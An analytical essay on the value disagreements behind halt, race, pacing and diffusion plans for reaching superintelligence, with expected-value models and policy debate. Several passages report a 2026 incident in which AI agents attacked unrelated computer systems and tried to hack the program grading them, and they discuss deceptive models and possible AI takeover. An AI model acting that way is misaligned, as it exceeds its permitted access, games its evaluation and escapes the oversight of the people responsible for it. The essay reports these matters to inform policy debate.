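# Value disagreements behind competing plans for the transition to superintelligence

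## Transition plans, and how disputes of value differ from disputes of fact

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, and major AI companies aim to build it. A transition plan is a proposal for how to get from today's AI to superintelligence, or how to avoid getting there. Governments, companies and researchers have published such plans, which may cover the whole world or a single state or company.

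Plans for the transition to superintelligence disagree even on whether to continue developing it. People usually attribute this to different expectations about how soon superintelligence will come, how hard it will be to make it do what its makers intend (the alignment problem), and whether rival states could keep an agreement. Planners also differ in what they value and in what they think anyone is entitled to do, and better forecasts would not remove those differences.

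The choice of plan has become pressing because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but were now writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he reported that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building its successors. He also pointed to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. If progress continues at anything like this speed, governments will have to choose a plan before researchers have settled the factual disputes.

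### Four types of plan

A halt plan would stop the development of superintelligence worldwide for a long or indefinite time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains one such plan, a draft treaty that would stay in force until AI development can proceed without risks such as human extinction.

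Under a race plan, one country or alliance reaches superintelligence first and keeps its lead. The US government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 is an example because it aims to win "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", though that goal covers much more than superintelligence.

A pacing plan lets development continue but slows it at set points through tests, waiting periods or government powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines such legislation, with required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

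A diffusion plan lets AI spread through society and relies on resilience and adaptation, without trying to stop the technology or win a race for it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out such a plan in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea.

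Actual plans can combine these types. Amodei wants to slow down but also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a race planner's premise. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave current, safe applications of AI available, so much ordinary diffusion could continue under a halt.

### Cruxes

People arguing about AI risk often borrow the term "crux" from *Double-Crux*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. The page defines a crux as any fact that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Suppose two people disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming because one believes there are crocodiles in it and the other does not. Whoever is wrong about the crocodiles would change their mind about swimming on learning the truth, so the two can stop debating and go and find out.

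Now suppose the two agree that the chance of a crocodile is one in a thousand. One goes in, and the other stays on the bank because she has small children and thinks a swim is not worth the risk. They still recommend different things, so the definition of a crux has to be wider. A question is a crux for a person if changing their answer to it would change their recommendation. A value crux is a crux about what matters or what is permissible, which facts alone do not settle.

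### What published lists of disagreements leave out

Several writers have listed the questions that divide people who think about AI risk, and most are questions of fact. The four main headings of the wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* are AI timelines, the probability of doom, takeoff dynamics (how suddenly AI would pull ahead of people, and whether one project could pull ahead of all the others) and the promise of particular lines of research. The difficulty of alignment and the prospects for cooperation both come under the probability of doom. A heading on "value specification" concerns the technical task of getting values into a machine. Apart from a passing mention of metaethics, the closest the page comes to a question about the disputants' own values is one unexplained line on how much weight to give the "asymmetry of risks".

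*The Crux List* is far longer, and its author concludes that there is "no compact central disagreement" to find. Many of its entries are about how likely one event is given another. But the first question is which futures count as catastrophic, and no forecast can answer that. In one scenario, people lose control to AI, despair, and choose to die out over time. In another, humanity keeps control only by giving up advanced AI altogether, perhaps under dystopian enforcement. The author reports that when someone put twenty concrete scenarios to people online, they disagreed strongly about most of them. Readers who care mainly about what will happen are told they can skip this part.

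Some of the neglect of values comes from defining a crux as a matter of fact. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* is a request for propositions whose truth or falsity would change a reader's estimate of the likelihood of existential catastrophe. The conviction that one's first duty is to one's own country would not change that estimate, so it could not go on the list even if it determined which plan its holder supported. The 2024 study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also focused on estimating risk. Researchers brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger, and built the exercise around forecasting it. Exercises like these are poor evidence that values matter little, since they would look much the same whether or not the participants had the same values.

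Collections with a more philosophical focus cover disputes of value only slightly better. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* covers machine consciousness, pre-emptive regulation, the link between capability and alignment, whether language models can produce new explanations, and whether AI will replace workers or assist them. Only the dispute over regulation is close to the question of what is worth risking, and the Cosmos Institute treats it mainly as a dispute about how to reason under uncertainty. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* includes risk tolerance, but lists it last, after three questions about evidence and expertise. Its author suspects that people who worry about AI are often more averse to risk than people who want to develop it at full speed, but offers this as a personal impression.

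When rival camps work together, they also talk mostly about predictions. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. Their remaining disagreements were nearly all factual, chiefly whether AI that automates AI research would cause an explosion of capability or run into bottlenecks in the outside world. They agreed that if AI able to do virtually everything people do arrived within a decade, the view of AI as a normal technology would have failed, so events could help settle that dispute. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to certain restrictions because they limit the liberty of people not directly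 responsible for the harm and bypass normal democratic procedure. A person could change their mind about timelines and still hold both objections.

### Giving two planners the same probabilities

One way to tell whether two planners disagree about facts or values is to suppose that they accept the same probabilities, and ask whether they would still recommend different plans. If they would recommend the same plan, their dispute was factual, but if they would still disagree and neither has made a mistake in reasoning, the remaining dispute is about values.

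Suppose two planners accept that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of human extinction and a 90% chance of great prosperity. If one would build it and the other would refuse, their disagreement is about values, since they share the same forecast. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. The example can allow for this if the planners agree on a probability of extinction for each plan, say 10% under a race and 3% under pacing.

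The two may differ over expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If extinction counts as 0, the continuation of ordinary life as 1, and success as V, then building with a 10% risk of extinction is worth 0.9 × V. A planner who thinks success would make life twice as good gets 1.8, which is more than the 1 from not building, and builds. A planner who thinks it would make life only 5% better gets 0.945 and refuses. The highest probability of human extinction at which a given set of values still favours developing the technology is called the extinction risk cutoff. In this simple model it equals 1 − 1/V, which is 50% for the first planner and a little under 5% for the second.

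Two planners who expect the same wealth can still assign different values to V if they disagree about utility curvature, which is how fast extra consumption or extra years lose value as one has more. Economists write it as γ or θ. With no curvature, ten times the income is ten times as good. With moderate curvature, each doubling of income adds the same amount of value, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. With strong curvature, the gains shrink so quickly that even limitless wealth is only somewhat better than comfort, and V stays close to 1.

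Planners also disagree about whose good to count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here those alive now. On an impersonal view, the good of possible future people counts too, whoever they turn out to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that two planners agree that waiting a century would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, but that nearly everyone now alive would die before the benefits came. Success now is worth 2 to the living, and all later generations together are worth 1,000 if humanity survives. The person-affecting view favors going ahead now, because the living would lose nearly all of an expected benefit of 1.8 by waiting. The impersonal view favors waiting, because the expected value of later generations would rise from 900 to 990, which far outweighs that loss.

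| | Build now (10% risk) | Wait a century (1% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1 |
| Future people count too | 0.9 × (2 + 1,000) = 901.8 | 1 + (0.99 × 1,000) = 991 |

Given the same probabilities, the person-affecting planner builds now and the impersonal planner waits. The impersonal planner's choice depends on scoring extinction as zero. *The standard case for delaying AI* contains an argument against that score, which is that AI systems that wiped out humanity could go on to build their own civilisation, so not all future moral value need be lost. If that civilisation were worth the same 1,000, building now would score slightly higher than waiting even on the impersonal view, at 1,001.8 against 1,001.

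Some planners would reject the whole calculation. Someone who believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent will refuse the 10% no matter how large V is.

People who agree on the probabilities may still choose differently because their values differ, but only at some levels of risk. If the risk were 99%, both planners in the first example would refuse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who believes that doesn't need unusual values to support a halt. Amodei believes that safe development is possible, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

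### Questions that mix fact and value

Many of the questions that planners argue about, such as how bad a rival's victory would be, have a factual part and an evaluative part. The factual part includes what the winning government would do with superintelligence, which may be hard to foresee, and how likely it is to set up a lasting tyranny, meaning a regime with so much control that nobody could remove it for the foreseeable future. The evaluative part includes whether life under such a regime would be nearly as bad as extinction or far better, and whether planners may count harm to their own country more heavily than the same harm elsewhere. Two people can therefore both answer "very bad" while disagreeing about both the facts and the values.

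The "probability of doom" has the same defect. A planner who counts a comfortable life under benevolent AI rule as doom will report a higher figure than one who does not, even if their forecasts are identical. For the test to work, the planners have to share probabilities for concrete events and then separately judge how good or bad each event would be. *The Crux List* recommends something close to this, giving each future a relative numerical value instead of classifying it as catastrophic or not.

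### The five value cruxes

Five value cruxes divide the plans:

- How high a risk of human extinction is acceptable for the sake of what superintelligence could bring?
- How much does the good of future generations count beside the good of people alive now?
- How much liberty may governments take away in order to make everyone safer?
- Does a planner owe loyalty first to their own country or to humanity as a whole?
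- Would AI succession, the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings that shape the future, be a loss?

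## The case for halting superintelligence

People who want to halt superintelligence disagree about how likely it is to kill everyone. Some think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Others think extinction is much less likely but would not accept even a one-in-ten risk. How much extinction risk is acceptable therefore matters far more to the second group.

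### Who is calling for a halt

The best-known case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and they want countries to act together to prevent it. Under a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also of MIRI, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large new training runs and research toward more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

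A much broader group signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories. The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. The institute now counts 134,015 signatures. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that in a US poll the institute released with the Statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

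On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The plaintiffs then cite the companies' own leaders, who they say put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on Earth.

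In their narrower legal argument, the plaintiffs allege that the companies broke a California law on unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. A judge could accept this based on hacking that has already happened, without deciding what risk of extinction is acceptable. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the next day. Even a complete victory would bind only five American developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

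### The argument, premise by premise

These documents differ in emphasis, but the full case for a worldwide halt has seven premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed before anyone knows how to align it. (Factual)
2. Current training methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend. (Factual)
3. A superintelligence with other goals would pursue them at humanity's expense, and people could not stop it. (Factual)
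4. Building superintelligence soon would therefore carry a large risk of human extinction. (Factual)
5. Having the benefits of superintelligence sooner does not justify a risk that large. (Evaluative)
6. Nothing short of a worldwide halt would lower the risk enough. (Mixed: how far each measure lowers the risk is a matter of fact, but how far is enough is a matter of value)
7. Countries could make a halt work, and its costs, including those to liberty, are worth bearing. (Mixed)

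Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly for the second and third premises. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare training an AI to growing a plant. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the answers improve, and engineers do not know how those numbers produce the AI's behavior. Their example of what can go wrong comes from evolution. Early humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but their descendants inherited a taste for sugar and went on to invent sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. An AI that learns to win people's approval might likewise acquire a drive that matches human welfare only under training conditions. Such an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, although most wish orangutans no harm.

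The explanation of why people would lose such a conflict is the most speculative part of the case. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to chess, where anyone can predict that a strong program will beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found their story of an AI that builds robot factories and then releases self-replicating nanotechnology hard to accept, and suspected that they had overlooked practical bottlenecks. The chess comparison does not address his objection, because the rules of chess give the program everything it needs to win.

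Scher and colleagues support the fifth premise by appealing to consistency. Societies already take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument against doing nothing but a weaker one for stopping altogether, because regulators who impose strict safety rules on nuclear plants still let them run.

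So the case for stopping needs the sixth premise, that no precaution short of a halt would be enough. Scher and colleagues consider a shorter pause in which AI systems do the alignment research themselves, but object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be dangerous before it was solved. They concede that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today, but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Someone who gave it a 95% chance of success might call it a reasonable bet, so here too the judgment depends partly on how much risk one will accept.

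### Near-certain doom and intolerable odds

A person who thinks extinction is nearly certain relies very little on the fifth premise. In the simple expected-value model, someone who puts the risk at 95% would build superintelligence only if success were worth more than 20 times ordinary life. Yudkowsky and Soares also place a high value on success. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the book's website, they say that they dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures" and that Yudkowsky once spent several years trying to hasten AI. He changed his mind when he realized that alignment would not come automatically. They can share the hopes of the people they want to stop because the two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if superintelligence were built.

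In the same model, with a 10% chance of failure, building is worthwhile once success is worth about 1.11 times ordinary life. Most people who expect superintelligence to cure diseases and end poverty would value success more highly than that. Anyone who still opposes building must be relying on some further value, such as concern for future generations or the belief that nobody may impose such a gamble on others.

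Scher and colleagues make both arguments. They believe developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and they also write that "even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough" to motivate a global halt. The second argument is aimed at the many experts who are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

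The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Statement, more clearly bases his support for a halt on values. In 2023 he put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, but he told Fortune (2025) that even a 1% chance of events like extinction or the destruction of democracies is "not acceptable". By that standard, lowering his estimate from 20% to 5% would not change his conclusion.

The plaintiffs in the California lawsuit take their risk estimates from the people they are suing, so their case also relies on a value judgment. They quote Amodei's view that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Amodei holds that view and runs a company that builds AI, while the plaintiffs see it as a reason to stop him. The disagreement is only partly about values, however. "Really, really badly" covers more than extinction, and Amodei also believes careful development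 can lower the risk, whereas the plaintiffs say the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm.

Cautious people who see a moderate chance of doom do not always support a halt. Aaronson was "not nearly as confident" of doom as Yudkowsky and Soares, yet he thought that a reader who agreed with only a quarter of their book should still want governments to be more careful. His examples of what to ask for were more safety and transparency regulation and more alignment research. He accepts much of the case for worry but not the sixth premise, so he ends up closer to a pacing plan.

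### Halting for now or for good

Most leading advocates of a halt want superintelligence eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler says the two want people to build superintelligence in the coming decades, but only after finding a safe way to do it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, on the grounds that people can slow its arrival but cannot prevent it.

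Signatories of the Statement disagree about whether superintelligence is a worthwhile goal. Bengio speaks of advancing safely toward it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal simply demands adequate safety measures and is not a ban in the usual sense. But the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral as well as dangerous. Both groups can accept the wording, because someone who never wants superintelligence can sign in the hope that the public will never agree to it.

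If a halt is temporary, planners have to compare building superintelligence now with building it later, and the choice depends on how much value would be lost by waiting. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction from p to p/10. Building now is worth (1 − p) × V, where V is the value of success. Building after the halt is worth (1 − p/10) × V × (1 − c), where c is the share of that value lost by waiting, for instance because people die before cures arrive. V cancels out of the comparison, so a larger V is no reason to hurry unless it also raises c. The halt is better as long as c is less than 0.9p / (1 − p/10).

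| Risk if built now | Risk after a halt | Largest share of the benefits worth losing to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 94% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The model assumes that the halt works and creates no dangers of its own. If the risk from building now is 95%, waiting is worthwhile even if nearly all the benefits are lost. If the risk is 10%, a person-affecting view could favor building now, because a delay of several decades might deprive people alive today of much more than 9% of what they stood to gain. An impersonal view would favor waiting.

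### Lost cures and lost growth

The most common objection to a halt is that people will die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Because everyone alive already faces death, he argues, people may have reason to accept the danger. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls such arguments for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

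Yudkowsky and Soares accept that delay would cost lives if superintelligence were safe. Their main answer is that a rogue superintelligence would kill the patients it was supposed to save. This argument is decisive if disaster is nearly certain, but much weaker if the chance of disaster is 10%, because the patients would then have a 90% chance of living to see the cures. They also object that nobody has asked the sick or their families whether they want to take the gamble.

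Their other replies, which do not depend on the odds, are that biomedical research can continue during a halt and that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, can speed it up. Harari and Moore likewise ask for AI tools that solve practical problems. Scher and colleagues would exempt AI for specific uses from their ban on research. But they would also forbid any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, so medical researchers would have to manage without more powerful general models. How many cures that would delay is a difficult factual question.

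Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend preserving the brains of the dying until medicine can revive them. Nobody has yet revived a person this way, but the two are confident that it would work because they expect advanced AI to do it. The suggestion is therefore of no use to people who hope a halt will last forever.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender America's technological lead. They argue only that racing toward superintelligence is worse, and don't claim that other policies would make up for these losses.

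### If the risk were 1%

If alignment research brought the risk of extinction down to 1%, supporters of a halt would probably split. Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main premise, and they already think it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence. They might still wait if a few more years would make it safer, but the table shows that little delay would then be worth it for people alive now. A signatory who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that the risk must become very low before anyone builds it: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". He could accept 1% without changing his values.

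Bengio's standard would keep the halt in place. Scher and colleagues' comparison with nuclear safety would too, because a danger hundreds of times less likely than 10% has a probability below 0.1%. Moore and Harari would presumably also refuse, since they see no need for superintelligence at any level of risk. The Statement would forbid development even at zero risk if the public did not want it.

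Maintaining a halt also carries risks. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If a secret project had a 5% chance of causing extinction and an open, careful one had a 1% chance, someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would end the halt.

Bengio's limit has a similar problem, because he applies it to the destruction of democracies as well as to extinction. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. If the treaty had even a 1% chance of ending democracy this way, a strict 1% limit would rule out the halt as well as superintelligence, and planners would still have to compare the two dangers.

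## The case for staying ahead of rivals, and for pacing from the lead

A worldwide halt works only if every country able to build superintelligence keeps to it. Supporters of racing doubt that China would, and conclude that the United States should build superintelligence first. Supporters of pacing also want the United States to stay ahead, but they would use part of its lead to slow down and make AI safer.

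### Why race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for a race in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. He thought vast numbers of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology a few decades ahead of Iraq's defeated its very large army with few losses.

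Aschenbrenner feared that a Chinese victory could lead to lasting tyranny. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might turn against them. A dictator with superintelligence could instead rely on obedient machines to watch every citizen and crush any revolt.

He also argued that a lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead of its rivals could stop for several months if its systems began to misbehave, whereas a country two months ahead might think it had to keep going. A person can therefore take the danger from AI seriously and still want to race.

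American officials have put more weight on winning. In a statement that opens the White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In September 2026 a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. According to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary, but said "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. He also thought winning would help with the risks.

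The full argument for a race plan has six premises:

| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would give whoever has it first a decisive advantage. | Factual |
| China will not agree to stop, or would not keep its word. | Factual |
| The United States can get there first and keep its lead. | Factual |
| The United States can control the superintelligence it builds. | Factual |
| Rule by the Chinese government would be a catastrophe. | Evaluative, given a forecast of what that government would do |
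| The US government owes most to its own citizens. | Evaluative |

A person can support racing without accepting the last premise. Someone who cares equally about people everywhere could support an American victory if they believed the alternative was tyranny for the whole world.

Supporters of a halt mainly attack the fourth premise, arguing that if nobody can control superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it first. The second premise is also uncertain, because no American government has proposed a halt to China and seen how it responds. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. This is some evidence that the two countries can cooperate, but a hotline does not require either to give up its place in the race.

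### From racing to pacing

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading proponent of faster progress. After the disclosure, he said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

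A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that this was needed because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by August 2, including those of Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company.

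Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagreed about how much risk to accept could therefore sign the same letter.

Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. But current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two of this work before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

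He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. By his own account, then, new facts changed his mind.

His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators about the same access as employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where current law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while the United States kept its export controls on China.

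### Amodei's proposed law

At the end of November, Amodei described what Congress should require. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would check that safety measures worked as described. The government could block the release, internal use or even training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

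The most unusual proposal is a waiting period meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. People could study the new model during that time, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

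Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

These waits would gain less time than their length suggests, partly because companies could continue their research with older models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively,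 and the six-week training delay would gain only two or three days.

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, the initial waiting period would add much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or from the government's power to block training.

Other companies quickly supported slower progress in principle. On the day of Amodei's September essay, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The November proposals received a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Yet on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which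 companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

The government has been less receptive. Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that when the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

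### What racers and pacers share

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause AI development temporarily or at least slow it down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). But in November Amodei wrote that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, which a race planner would share, are that he wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, sees great benefits in AI, and believes people can build it safely.

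The two camps therefore share important values. Both regard an authoritarian victory as a disaster, want the benefits of advanced AI, and accept some risk to everyone to get them. How far either position depends on putting one's own country first is a separate question, since a person could fear authoritarian rule for the whole world's sake.

Their main disagreement is about how dangerous American AI is. Trump expects the disasters people warn about won't happen. His adviser David Sacks says the fears are "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Amodei thinks a catastrophic failure could be months away. If Trump and Sacks shared that forecast, they might accept a slowdown without changing their values.

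They might still refuse, because slowing down could give China more chance to catch up. How much of a lead to give up for a lower risk of extinction depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with extinction, which is partly a question of value. Amodei also argues that society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time to debate it publicly. This would be a reason for pacing even if the technical risks were lower than he thinks.

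Pacing from the lead also requires a lead long enough to cover the delay. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, a delay of up to five months could use most of that lead. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to technology. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security, and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

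Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. The choice between pacing alone and negotiating first depends heavily on the factual question of whether alignment needs a few more months or many more years.

### Is pacing regulatory capture?

Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that a large company with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of the requirements. He says the requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

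One reply is that Amodei wants these rules for frontier companies, so most small custom models should be exempt if Congress defines the frontier carefully. The waiting period would also be a strange way to keep competitors out, because it would hold back the companies with the best models, including Anthropic, while others caught up.

Sacks has a better case against compulsory tests and audits, since a new company trying to reach the frontier might have to pay for them before it earned much. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which is close to what Sacks suspects. But rules that suit Anthropic could also make AI safer, so Amodei's motives don't determine whether Congress should adopt them.

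Sacks's alternative is for the companies to slow down by themselves. In September he told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). But the pressure the employees described comes from competition, and without legal protection companies may be unable to agree on a common pace. Each would then have to slow down alone and hope the others followed.

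Sacks also argues that product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, disciplines them better than government approvals would. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation to it. The threat of lawsuits may well be enough to make companies careful about ordinary accidents, but it is a poor safeguard against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Whether Sacks's proposal is adequate therefore depends on whether he is right that the fears are overblown or Amodei is right to take them seriously.

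Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but sees it as a reason for regulation. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection because they would make pacing a legal duty and let the government overrule the companies.

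### Does pacing still gamble with everyone?

Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was suggesting slowing to 50, but the details made him think 85 was closer. Either way, his advice is "You need to stop the car!" In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that nobody could stop. Waiting 14 days each time would delay that AI by only 84 days, even if no progress took place during the waits.

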